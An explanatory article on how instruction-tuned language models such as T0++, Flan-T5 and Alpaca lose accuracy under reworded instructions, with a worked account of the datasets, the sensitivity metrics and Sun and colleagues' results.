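# How instruction-tuned language models respond to rephrased task instructions, and whether soft prompts can make them more robust

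## What are instruction-tuned models, and what counts as a rephrasing?

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-predicting neural network that its developers have trained further on many tasks, each described in ordinary language. This training is meant to let people give the model a new task by describing it, such as summarising a letter or choosing the right answer from four options. But people seldom word the same request identically, and the model may answer correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. Phrasing sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or accuracy when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning.

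In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) measured the effect of rephrasing instructions on two large benchmarks. They also proposed a soft prompt as a remedy. A soft prompt is a few trainable vectors placed before the input, and training it leaves the model itself unchanged. They presented the work as a spotlight poster at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

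### How instruction tuning works

Every instruction-tuned model is first pretrained to predict words over a very large body of text. T5, a Google model from which two of the model families below descend, learned to fill in passages that its developers had removed from web pages. Pretraining of this kind doesn't resemble answering a request. Instruction tuning therefore trains the model on requests paired with replies, made mostly from older datasets that researchers had built to train and test programs on single tasks.

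Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Each record in such a dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) turns the record into a request with a template, which is an instruction with slots for the record's fields. One template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A second template produces the answer by translating the labels 0, 1 and 2 into "yes", "maybe" and "no". If the premise is "A woman is slicing bread", the hypothesis is "A woman is in a kitchen" and the label is 1, the model receives the question with both sentences filled in, and training adjusts its weights to make "maybe" a more probable continuation.

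The same record can go through several templates. *PromptSource* (Bach and colleagues, 2022) describes the software in which volunteers wrote these templates. Bach and colleagues encouraged them to write five to ten wordings per dataset, or more, and wanted to find out whether training on varied wordings would make a model less sensitive to wording later. So the people who built these collections were worried about phrasing sensitivity from the start and were already trying to train it out of models.

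In the last step, mixing, Sanh and colleagues pooled and shuffled the examples from all their training datasets, so a batch might contain a summary, a trivia question and a film review. Some datasets were a hundred times larger than others and would have dominated the mixture. When sampling, they therefore counted any dataset of more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by the number of its templates.

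### Three collections and the models that came from them

The templates above belong to the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), which held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets in October 2021. Thirty-six contributors in eight countries wrote them, and their main rule was that a fluent English speaker new to the task should understand the wording. Sanh and colleagues trained their T0 models on part of P3. T0++, the variant with the broadest training mixture, has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

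Google's Flan 2022 followed a year later. It combines the P3 datasets with two other collections, Flan 2021 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adds data for reasoning, dialogue and program writing (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, *The Flan Collection*, 2023). Some of its templates contain only an instruction, some also contain solved examples, and some call for step-by-step reasoning. Flan-T5 is T5 further trained on this mixture.

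Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built *Alpaca* by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. As examples, they showed text-davinci-003 175 instruction-answer pairs that people had written. The total cost was less than $600. Each of the 52,000 instructions is unique, whereas a P3 template recurs many times with different records in its slots.

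| Collection | Date | Size | Who wrote the instructions | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3 | October 2021 | 62 tasks, 12 million examples | volunteer researchers | T0, T0+, T0++ (11 billion parameters) |
| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | 1,836 tasks, 15 million examples | authors of earlier collections, plus Google | Flan-T5 (80 million to 11 billion), Flan-PaLM |
| Alpaca | March 2023 | 52,000 examples | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca (7 billion; Sun and colleagues also test a 13-billion version) |

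The task counts for P3 and Flan 2022 come from Longpre and colleagues, who warn that the counts are estimates because each collection defines "task" differently. They list 62 tasks in P3, for example, where Sanh and colleagues count 62 datasets in 12 tasks. Flan 2022 is certainly broader than P3, but by less than the thirtyfold difference in the task counts.

These models are old and small by 2026 standards, but they are useful here because anyone can look up which instructions they were trained on. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, or even for some models with public weights. Sun and colleagues left out Llama2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, because Meta had not released its instruction data.

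### Zero-shot use, and observed and unobserved phrasings

Using a model zero-shot means giving it only the instruction and the input. A few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples, and a model can pick up from them what sort of answer is wanted even if the instruction is odd. Without examples, the model has to get this from the instruction. Instruction tuning was supposed to make zero-shot use practical, since a person with a new task often has no solved examples. That person writes the instruction in whatever words come naturally and cannot know which wordings were in the training data.

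Sun and colleagues build their study on the distinction between observed and unobserved phrasings. A valid wording of an instruction is observed if it appeared in the model's instruction-tuning data and unobserved if it did not. They collected observed phrasings by going through the published collections by hand and picking instructions general enough to suit any task of a given type. For unobserved phrasings, they asked graduate students in natural language processing to write the instruction they would use themselves.

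Whether an instruction counts as observed or unobserved depends on the model. A template from P3 is observed for T0++ and may well be unobserved for Alpaca. For Flan-T5 it could be either, because Flan 2022 includes the P3 datasets. The labels describe only the wording of the instruction, not the question inserted into it. MMLU, one of the two benchmarks, is not part of Flan 2022, so its questions should be new to a Flan-T5 model whichever instruction is used.

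The first figure in the ICLR submission of *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* shows one question under both kinds of phrasing. The model must complete the sentence "Deserts are in extremely dry environments, so liquids will naturally be" with (A) rainbow, (B) plentiful, (C) meager, or (D) talented.

| | Observed phrasing | Unobserved phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
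| What the instruction asks for | "you have to pick the correct option" and reply with its letter | select the correct answer from the four letters "after carefully examining each answer" |
| What else it contains | a stock opening about a task definition and an input | a remark that the question needs expert-level knowledge |
| The model's answer | C (right) | A (wrong) |

No person would answer differently under these two instructions. They aren't strictly synonymous, because the unobserved one describes the question as a matter for experts, which it plainly isn't. But they ask for the same thing, which is the sense of "equivalent" that matters to a user. The figure is a hand-picked example, so it shows that such flips happen but not how often.

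The observed phrasing has "correct option" in the figure but "incorrect option" in the ten templates that share this instruction in Sun and colleagues' appendix. One of the two is probably a transcription error. If the appendix were right, the observed phrasing would be a request for a wrong answer.

### What is and is not a rephrasing

The students' instructions for MMLU fairly represent natural rephrasing. One begins "What is the answer to the question:", another begins "I am working with an exam question that has four different options," and a third tells the model to act as a domain expert. A real user might type any of them, and the right answer is the same for all of them. Studies of prompt sensitivity often group this kind of variation with other changes to the prompt, which have different causes and may need different fixes.

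Formatting changes keep the wording of an instruction but alter things like separators, capitals, line breaks and labels. For example, two of the Flan templates open with the same heading and instruction, and differ only in whether they label the question and answer "Problem:" and "Solution:" or "Q:" and "A:". Most of the variety among the Flan templates is of this sort. Sun and colleagues count 50 observed question-answering templates for Flan, but these come from five source tasks, each in ten wrappers, so they contain only about five different instructions. The 20 templates that students wrote for MMLU, by contrast, are 20 separate attempts at wording the request. Comparing how much accuracy varies within each set therefore partly compares formatting with rewording.

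Typing errors and adversarial edits damage the text of an instruction. One student instruction for MMLU reads "Select tha answer from", presumably by accident. An adversarial edit is deliberate damage, usually introduced by a program, that is meant to make the model fail. PromptBench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of automatically generated adversarial prompts. In work from the same year, Gu and colleagues deleted words from instructions, among other changes. A model that fails on adversarial edits may still cope with instructions from ordinary users, who are not searching for its weak points.

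Models should be insensitive to changes in an instruction only when its meaning stays the same, and some changes alter the task. For a dataset in which the model must name the language of a sentence, Sun and colleagues inserted "not" into the instruction, so that it asks for a language in which the sentence is not written. The answer should then change, and a model that still named the sentence's language would be failing to follow the instruction.

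There is no sharp line between rephrasing an instruction and changing the task. Bach and colleagues found in early experiments that templates tended to perform worse when they did not state the permitted answers. Leaving out the answers doesn't change the task, but it does withhold information. A few of the student instructions do something similar. One of the benchmark tasks asks whether a question has a knowable answer and gives two options. One student's template never shows the options and just tells the model to output "B" if the answer is unknown and "A" otherwise. This could be considered a rephrasing of the other templates or a slightly different task, so a drop in accuracy on it is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than a drop on "What is the answer to the question:".

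### The benchmarks, and two ways to read an answer

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities, business, health and other fields. Every question has four options, so one general instruction can work for the whole benchmark. BIG-bench Lite is a selection of 24 tasks from BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of 204. Its tasks include matching a line of Python code to an English description, naming the language of a sentence, and answering questions on Hindu mythology. These have so little in common that each task needs instructions that fit it.

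A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), not a choice among four options. There are two common ways to turn these probabilities into an answer that someone can mark.

Under rank scoring the evaluator takes the listed options one at a time, computes how probable the model makes each, and records the most probable as the answer. For an option c made up of tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, after a prompt x, the score is

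log p(c | x) = log p(c₁ | x) + log p(c₂ | x, c₁) + …

Every term is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. Sanh and colleagues, who call the method rank classification, chose not to correct for length, for simplicity. The problem does not arise when the options are single letters.

Suppose that, given an instruction, a model assigns a probability of 0.31 to "A", 0.29 to "C", and the remaining 0.40 to "The", as the start of a sentence. Rank scoring compares only the answer options, so it records A. A rewording that moved 0.02 from A to C would change the recorded answer to C.

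Under free generation, the model writes its reply token by token and the evaluator marks the text. In the same example, if the model always continued with its most probable token, the reply would open with "The", and its answer would depend on the rest of the sentence. Free generation is closer to what a user sees, but it is harder to mark, because "C", "meager" and "The answer is (C)" are all correct and only one of them will match the answer key exactly. Sun and colleagues used rank scoring on MMLU and BIG-bench Lite for that reason, and report that in most cases it gave the same accuracy as exact matching. Summaries and translations have no list of options to rank, so for those they let the model write and measured the overlap with a reference text.

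The evaluation method can affect how sensitive a model appears, and it can also make part of an instruction irrelevant. For example, one student template for MMLU calls for a letter and a chain-of-thought explanation of the choice. A model that generates text freely can produce both. Under rank scoring, the evaluator compares the four letters immediately after the prompt, so the model never writes the explanation.

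## How is sensitivity to phrasing measured across many tasks?

To measure how often rewording an instruction changes a model's answer, an evaluator collects several phrasings of each task's instruction, checks that they ask for the same thing, and runs every example under every phrasing. For each task, this produces a grid of scores with one row per phrasing and one column per example, which the evaluator then summarises. Most of the disagreement about how sensitive models are comes from differences in which phrasings evaluators choose and how they summarise the scores.

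Benchmarks have usually relied on a single instruction per task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) built a large collection of paraphrased instructions and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of 6.5 million instances. Changing the instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. They concluded that evaluators should use several phrasings and several metrics, because people comparing models need different information from people building a product on one.

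### Where the phrasings come from

People can write the rephrased instructions. For *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, 36 graduate students wrote 319 unobserved instructions. Sun and colleagues used 160 of these: the 20 for MMLU and ten for each of 14 BIG-bench Lite tasks. They asked each student for only one instruction per task, so that no single writer's habits could dominate. This method is probably the closest to real use, but it needs people who understand each task, and ten phrasings aren't many for finding the worst one. The students also had experience with instruction-tuned models, so they might word instructions in ways that suit these models better than most users would.

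Reusing existing templates from PromptSource, the collection behind P3, takes less work. Sadrieh (2026) does this in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, with between 4 and 15 templates per dataset. T0 and Flan-T5 were trained on many of these templates, so those templates can't be used to test how the two models handle new phrasings. Sadrieh therefore starts from models with no instruction tuning, trains them on 48 datasets, and tests them on 11 others with their own templates.

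Language models can also write as many phrasings as needed. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) asked the models under test to reword a task description by changing its length or adding unnecessary words, and used 30 versions of each description, including the original. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 paraphrases of every prompt. These paraphrases reword the question itself, not just a general instruction around it, so they test something slightly different from the students' templates. GPT-3.5 flagged quite a few MMLU prompts as violent or biased, mostly from the moral scenarios subject, and Chatterjee and colleagues removed them from the analysis.

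Models tend to repeat themselves when they generate many versions of a prompt. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) needed 100 versions of a prompt for a model that grades other models' answers. They had ChatGPT write 10,000 and deleted versions that were too similar.

| Source of phrasings | Typical number | Main cost | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
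| Written by people for the study | 10 to 20 per task | expert time for every new task | few phrasings, from an unrepresentative group of writers |
| PromptSource | 4 to 15 per dataset | checking old templates by hand | no unobserved phrasings for models trained on P3 |
| Generated by a model | 20 to 100 or more | checking that the meaning survived | wordings that people use but the generating model doesn't |

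The kind of prompt change tested can greatly affect the result. Chatterjee and colleagues also made 20 versions of each prompt with spelling errors and 20 with different formatting. On their sensitivity index, defined below, Llama-2 7B (a 2023 model) scored 0.16 on MMLU for paraphrases and 1.12 for formatting changes, so a pooled score would mostly reflect formatting.

### Checking the phrasings and running them

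The simplest way to check the phrasings is to have a person read each one. Sadrieh kept a template only if it fitted the current version of the dataset, preserved the type of task, and gave the model enough information to answer. One template failed the second test because it turned HellaSwag, in which the model picks the right ending for a passage, into a topic classification task. Another read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and the correct answer was "other location", a category name that nobody could guess. A template like this lowers every model's worst-case score and makes the models look more sensitive than they are.

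With thousands of paraphrases, researchers often automate the check that each one keeps the original meaning. A second model turns each prompt into a vector, and a program keeps the paraphrases whose vectors are closest to the original's. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaces medical terms in questions with supposed synonyms, then filters the reworded questions this way. One example replaces "auscultation" with "stethoscope". These words are closely related, but auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument for doing it. Vector similarity largely measures relatedness, so it's a weak test of whether two prompts mean the same thing. Keeping only the closest paraphrases also biases the set towards small changes.

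Running the grid is simple but takes a lot of computing, because every added phrasing means another pass through the dataset. Sun and colleagues report 600 hours of computing for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 alone, and about 2,000 hours for all eight models. If a model picks its words at random, its answer can also change between two runs of the same prompt, and an evaluator might mistake that change for an effect of phrasing. Both Errica and colleagues and Sadrieh therefore set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero.

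### Measures based on dataset accuracy

Let s(e, p) be the score on example e under phrasing p, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With m examples, the accuracy of a phrasing is

acc(p) = (1/m) Σₑ s(e, p)

Several common measures use only these accuracies and ignore which examples the model got right.

The **mean gap** between observed and unobserved phrasings is the main measure in Sun and colleagues' study:

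mean gap = average of acc(p) over observed phrasings − average of acc(p) over unobserved phrasings

It can be zero even if accuracy varies wildly within each group. The **standard deviation across phrasings** captures that variation. If k phrasings have an average accuracy of M,

standard deviation = √[(1/k) Σₚ (acc(p) − M)²]

**Global spread** is the difference between the best phrasing and the worst, and **worst-phrasing accuracy** is the lower end of that range:

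global spread = maxₚ acc(p) − minₚ acc(p)

worst-phrasing accuracy = minₚ acc(p)

Global spread is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of phrasings. If the accuracies of possible phrasings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 4.7 points for 5 phrasings, 7.5 for 20 and 10 for 100, even though the model is equally sensitive in each case. Published spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of phrasings. The standard deviation depends much less on the number of phrasings.

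### Measures based on individual examples

Two phrasings can have the same accuracy and still produce different answers to many questions. To detect these differences, some measures compare the results for each example across phrasings.

**Answer consistency** is the share of pairs of phrasings under which the model gives the same answer to an example, averaged over all examples. Writing a(e, p) for the answer, and counting a pair as 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise,

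answer consistency = (1/m) Σₑ [share of pairs p, q with a(e, p) = a(e, q)]

No answer key is necessary for this. But the phrasings do have to call for the same form of answer, and PromptSource templates sometimes don't: one may expect "yes" where another expects "true". Sadrieh's measures use correctness scores, which avoids the problem. **Local variance** takes the variance of the score on one example across the k phrasings, and averages this over examples. If s̄(e) is the mean score on example e,

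v(e) = (1/k) Σₚ (s(e, p) − s̄(e))²

local variance = (1/m) Σₑ v(e)

An example that the model gets wrong under every phrasing has zero variance, so a very weak model can look very robust. Sadrieh therefore also reports **local variance restricted to solvable examples**, where an example is solvable if the model answers it correctly under at least one phrasing:

restricted local variance = average of v(e) over solvable examples

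For free-text answers, Sadrieh mainly uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. Scores run from 0 to 1, so Sadrieh sets a threshold of 0.375 for counting an answer as correct.

The **local span** is the gap between the best and worst phrasing for each example, again averaged over examples:

local span = (1/m) Σₑ [maxₚ s(e, p) − minₚ s(e, p)]

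It can never be smaller than the global spread. Choosing the best phrasing separately for each example does at least as well as choosing one for the whole dataset, and choosing the worst separately does at least as badly. The **interaction fraction** uses the difference between the two:

interaction fraction = 1 − global spread / local span

The measure is zero if one phrasing is best or tied for best on every example and another is worst or tied for worst on every example. It gets close to one if the best and worst phrasings change from example to example and no phrasing is much better overall.

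Suppose phrasings A, B and C have these scores on four examples.

| Phrasing | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

On three of the four examples, whether the model answers correctly depends on the phrasing. Accuracy is still 75% for all three phrasings, so the global spread is 0 and the model would appear perfectly robust if judged by accuracy alone. The gap between the best and worst scores is 1 on the three phrasing-sensitive examples and 0 on the fourth, so the local span is 0.75. Each of the three has a mean score of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9, so the local variance is (3 × 2/9)/4, or 0.167. The interaction fraction is 1 − 0/0.75 = 1.

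By comparison, phrasings D, E and F score 1111, 1110 and 1100. Their average accuracy is also 75%, but D is never worse than E, and E is never worse than F. We assume that each question has two possible answers.

| Measure | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Standard deviation across phrasings | 0 | 20 points |
| Global spread | 0 | 50 points |
| Worst-phrasing accuracy | 75% | 50% |
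| Answer consistency | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Local span | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Local variance | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Interaction fraction | 1 | 0 |

D, E and F are far more sensitive by the first group of measures, while A, B and C are far more sensitive by the local ones. Both rankings are valid. A company choosing one instruction for a product should worry about the D, E, F pattern, because it might choose F. Someone who asks a single question and wants to know whether rewording it would change the answer should worry more about A, B and C.

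Adding a fifth example that the model fails under all three phrasings would lower the local variance of A, B and C from 0.167 to 0.133, but local variance computed only on solvable examples would stay at 0.167. Worst-phrasing accuracy also has a stricter form, which counts an example as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every phrasing. In the original grid, the stricter form is 25% for A, B and C, compared with 75% for the usual form.

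### How much depends on the individual example

Sadrieh computed the interaction fraction for four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B) on the 11 test datasets and found an average of 54%. So in these experiments, comparing dataset accuracies would miss more than half of the gap between the best and worst phrasing on a typical example. The table gives the average and the range across the four models, with the three rounds of ANLI combined.

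| Dataset | What the model decides | Templates | Average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 9 | 76% | 51–93% |
| ANLI | whether one text follows from another (deliberately hard cases) | 15 | 75% | 50–90% |
| RTE | whether one text follows from another | 9 | 63% | 55–70% |
| StoryCloze | which ending fits a short story | 5 | 55% | 29–75% |
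| COPA | which cause or effect is more plausible | 7 | 54% | 26–80% |
| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 10 | 42% | 30–54% |
| CB | whether a text commits its author to a claim | 15 | 34% | 15–52% |
| WinoGrande | which noun fills a gap | 6 | 33% | 21–47% |
| HellaSwag | which ending fits a passage | 5 | 15% | 7–21% |

HellaSwag is the exception because a few of its templates do badly on nearly all examples. The fraction is lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen. (Sadrieh's text gives 50% for the larger Llama, but the table gives 53.4%, and only the table's figure fits the overall average of 54%.) These numbers are averages over all the training methods the thesis compares, including ones meant to reduce sensitivity, so they may not hold for models trained in the ordinary way.

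A common response to phrasing sensitivity is to try several instructions on a small labelled sample and keep the best. This should work well on HellaSwag, where avoiding the bad templates removes most of the problem. It would achieve much less on WiC or ANLI, where even the best template fails on many examples that another gets right. In the A, B, C grid, searching for the best phrasing gains nothing, even though each example has a phrasing that works. Sadrieh concludes that reselecting or reweighting templates can't eliminate this kind of sensitivity. A remedy has to act on individual examples, for instance by training the model differently or by taking a vote among the answers to several phrasings. A vote would get all four examples in the grid right, though real errors rarely fall in a pattern that a vote can fully correct.

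The best template from such a search may not be much use for other subjects or models either. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates and ranked the templates in each of the 57 subjects. For each model, they measured how well the rankings agreed across subjects using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. The highest value was 0.45, for Gemma-7B-it, and all other models were notably lower. Within a subject, no particular templates worked consistently better across models.

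The interaction fraction is also high when a model guesses. If a model in effect tosses a coin for every combination of 1,000 examples and 15 phrasings, at least one phrasing will succeed and one will fail on almost every example, so the local span is nearly 1. The phrasings' accuracies will all be near 50%, with an expected spread of only about 5 or 6 points. The interaction fraction is then roughly 0.95, even though no phrasing suits any example better than another. A high value on a hard dataset like ANLI could therefore partly reflect a model that is close to guessing. Searching for one best phrasing wouldn't help such a model either, but 54% is not evidence that particular wordings systematically suit particular questions.

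### Measures that don't need an answer key

Correctness scores have a blind spot of their own. A model that answers B under every phrasing, when the right answer is C, gets the same scores as one that wanders between A, B and D. Chatterjee and colleagues designed the POSIX index to tell these apart. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to its own responses. Take N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, and let yⱼ be the model's response to xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens. Then

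ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by Lⱼ makes short and long responses comparable, which lets the index cover free-form writing as well as multiple choice. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a dataset.

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the index to rise with the number of different responses, how evenly the responses are distributed, how much they differ in meaning, and how much the model's confidence changes when the response stays the same. Their plots for MMLU show all of these relationships. Only the last appears directly in the formula, and it can outweigh the others. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.31 and C 0.29 under one phrasing, and the reverse under another. The answer changes, but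 ψ is only 0.07. If instead the probability of A drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays the same and ψ is 0.55. POSIX therefore measures how far the model's probabilities move, and answer consistency is still needed to measure whether the final answer changes.

It also requires access to those probabilities, and the number to compute grows with the square of the number of phrasings. Chatterjee and colleagues use 21 versions of a prompt, which means computing 441 probabilities, whereas measuring accuracy takes 21 answers.

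Errica and colleagues work from predicted classes, so their two metrics also suit models that return only text. For an input x, let p(c | x) be the probability of class c averaged over all phrasings. With C classes,

sensitivity(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x) / ln C

This is the entropy of the predictions, scaled from 0, when all phrasings give the same class, to 1, when the predictions divide evenly among all classes. In the A, B, C grid, which has two classes, examples 1 to 3 each have a sensitivity of 0.92 and example 4 has 0, for an average of 0.69. Low sensitivity doesn't imply good answers. With a simple prompt, Llama 3 70B had a sensitivity of 0.04 on a dataset of scientific abstracts and 0.13 on one of short questions, but its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was lower on the abstracts, at 0.63 compared with 0.85.

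The formula isolates the effect of phrasing only if each prompt yields a single class, as it nearly does at temperature zero. If the formula used the model's full probabilities, a model that always split its probability equally between two classes, whatever the wording, would have the maximum sensitivity of 1.

Their other metric, consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ that belong to the same class:

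consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |p(c | x) − p(c | x′)|

Averaging over all such pairs gives the consistency for that class. This differs from answer consistency, which compares phrasings on one input. Errica and colleagues suggest using class consistency to diagnose the cause of sensitivity. If sensitivity is above zero and consistency is high, rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, so the prompt needs work. If consistency is low, the problem is probably the model.

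That advice can mislead, because p(c | x) depends on how many phrasings failed, not which ones. If the four examples in the A, B, C grid all belong to one class, consistency is 0.875, which is high, so the advice would be to improve the prompt. But each of the first three examples fails under a different phrasing, and no phrasing is better than the others, as the interaction fraction of 1 correctly indicates.

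### Averaging over tasks

Averaging over the datasets in a benchmark can hide sensitivity to phrasing, just as averaging over the examples in a dataset can. Maia Polo and colleagues found fairly small differences between templates on MMLU when they averaged each template's accuracy over all 57 subjects. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. Different templates work best in different subjects, so the differences largely cancel in the overall average. Someone who uses a model only for law or only for chemistry gets no benefit from this cancellation. The 100 templates vary mainly in formatting, so the 10-point gap shouldn't be read as the effect of rewording. Some of the gap will also be chance, because each subject has only about 250 questions.

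Averages can also make an effect look more general than it is. Sun and colleagues' overall figure is the plain average of four groups of results: MMLU, and the question-answering, yes-or-no and multi-class tasks of BIG-bench Lite. For Alpaca-7B, the mean gap between observed and unobserved phrasings is 5.6 points overall, but it is 15.7 points on multi-class tasks and between 1.4 and 3.3 on the other three groups. For T0++, the overall gap of 2.8 points is almost entirely due to a gap of 11.4 on yes-or-no tasks, and the unobserved phrasings did slightly better on two of the other groups.

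The overall figure also depends on how the tasks are weighted. MMLU has 57 of the 71 tasks but counts for a quarter of the figure. Weighting every task equally would reduce Alpaca-7B's gap from 5.6 points to about 2.7. Neither weighting is the correct one, since the choice depends on whether MMLU is treated as one kind of task or 57, but readers who see only the overall figure can't tell that a choice was made.

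The overall standard deviations in the same results are also averages of the four groups' standard deviations, and one of them is evidently a misprint. Sun and colleagues give 14.0 for Alpaca-13B on unobserved phrasings, but the four groups' values are 0.8, 5.7, 5.6 and 7.5, which average 4.9.

### Estimating the full distribution from a sample of runs

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing a model on every question with 100 phrasings takes 1.4 million runs. Maia Polo and colleagues propose PromptEval, a method that estimates the model's accuracy with each of the 100 phrasings from a small fraction of those runs. They report good estimates on MMLU from about 2% of the runs, the number needed to evaluate two phrasings in full.

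The program first chooses which cells of the grid to run. It repeatedly pairs the phrasing that has the fewest runs so far with the example that has the fewest, breaking ties at random. This prevents a common problem with purely random sampling, where some phrasings end up with hardly any data.

The second step fits a statistical model from educational testing, where exam boards use it to compare students who sat different questions. In its basic form, the Rasch model, every phrasing has a quality θₚ and every example a difficulty βₑ. The probability of a correct answer is

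P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₚ − βₑ)))

If a phrasing happens to be tested on easy examples, its raw average will be too high. The fitted model corrects for this by accounting for the difficulty of each example. More elaborate versions of PromptEval estimate θₚ from features of the phrasing, such as its line breaks and colons, or from a vector that represents its text. The estimate for a phrasing with few runs can then draw on results from similar phrasings.

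In the last step, PromptEval combines what it has observed with what it predicts. If λ is the share of examples actually run under phrasing p,

estimated acc(p) = λ × (accuracy on those examples) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted probability on the rest)

For instance, if the model gets 14 of 20 examples right under one phrasing, and its fitted probability of success averages 0.65 on the other 80, its estimated accuracy is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.66. Repeating this for every phrasing gives a distribution of accuracies, from which an evaluator can choose the percentile that suits their purpose. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user without that skill would get.

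The method was tested on already complete grids from MMLU and two other benchmarks, and compared with simply averaging the sampled scores. Even the basic version did much better than averaging. With as few as 200 runs per task, the more elaborate versions usually estimated the median accurately. The extremes were harder to estimate and needed more runs, which is a drawback because the low end shows how much a poor phrasing can hurt performance.

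PromptEval also measures sensitivity only at the global level, because its Rasch model gives each phrasing one quality and each example one difficulty, with no term for a phrasing that suits some examples and not others. For A, B and C, it could correctly report three accuracies of 75% without showing that the answers change between phrasings. Answer consistency can be estimated without running the full grid. An evaluator can run each example under just two phrasings, picked at random for each example, and the share of examples on which the two answers agree is an unbiased estimate of the full-grid value. The local span has no such shortcut, because finding the best and worst phrasing for an example requires trying them all.

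## How much accuracy is lost on phrasings absent from training?

*Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* found that five models released between 2021 and 2023 lost an average of 2.2 to 5.6 points of accuracy when people worded the instructions themselves instead of reusing wordings from the training data. On a typical dataset, four of the five models lost about a point or less, but three of the five lost more than 30 points on a single dataset.

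### How the comparison worked

For each model and dataset, Sun and colleagues compared the average accuracy on observed phrasings, taken from that model's own training collection, with the average accuracy on the graduate students' phrasings. Flan-T5 had 50 observed phrasings for question answering, 35 for multi-class classification (choosing one of several categories) and 18 for yes-or-no tasks. Alpaca had 20, 20 and 11, and T0++ had 13, 8 and 7. MMLU counted as question answering. Of the 14 BIG-bench Lite tasks that Sun and colleagues used, eight were question answering, four yes-or-no and two multi-class. They dropped the other ten for reasons such as emojis that the models couldn't read.

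The observed phrasings were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Each had to suit every task of its type, so they are as general as "Pick one category for the following text". The students wrote each of their BIG-bench instructions for one particular task, so a model that followed both kinds equally well should have done at least as well with the students' instructions.

| Model | Observed | Unobserved | Loss | Median loss across datasets | Standard deviation, observed | Standard deviation, unobserved |
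| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| T0++ (11B) | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The accuracies and standard deviations are averages over the four groups of tasks described earlier, with the misprint for Alpaca-13B corrected. The median is taken over the 14 BIG-bench tasks and MMLU, which counts as one dataset, and one or two extreme results affect it much less than they affect the average. Flan-T5-11B has the smallest average loss but the largest median loss.

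Accuracy also varies more from one phrasing to another when the phrasings are unobserved. The standard deviation roughly doubles for the Alpaca models and grows by a factor of two and a half to three for the Flan-T5 models. Some of the increase for Flan-T5 must come from the choice of phrasings, because its observed question-answering templates differ mostly in formatting. For T0++, the standard deviation rises only from 2.3 to 2.8. Many volunteers worded its training templates independently, and that variety may have made the model less sensitive to phrasing, as Bach and colleagues had hoped, but one model isn't enough to tell.

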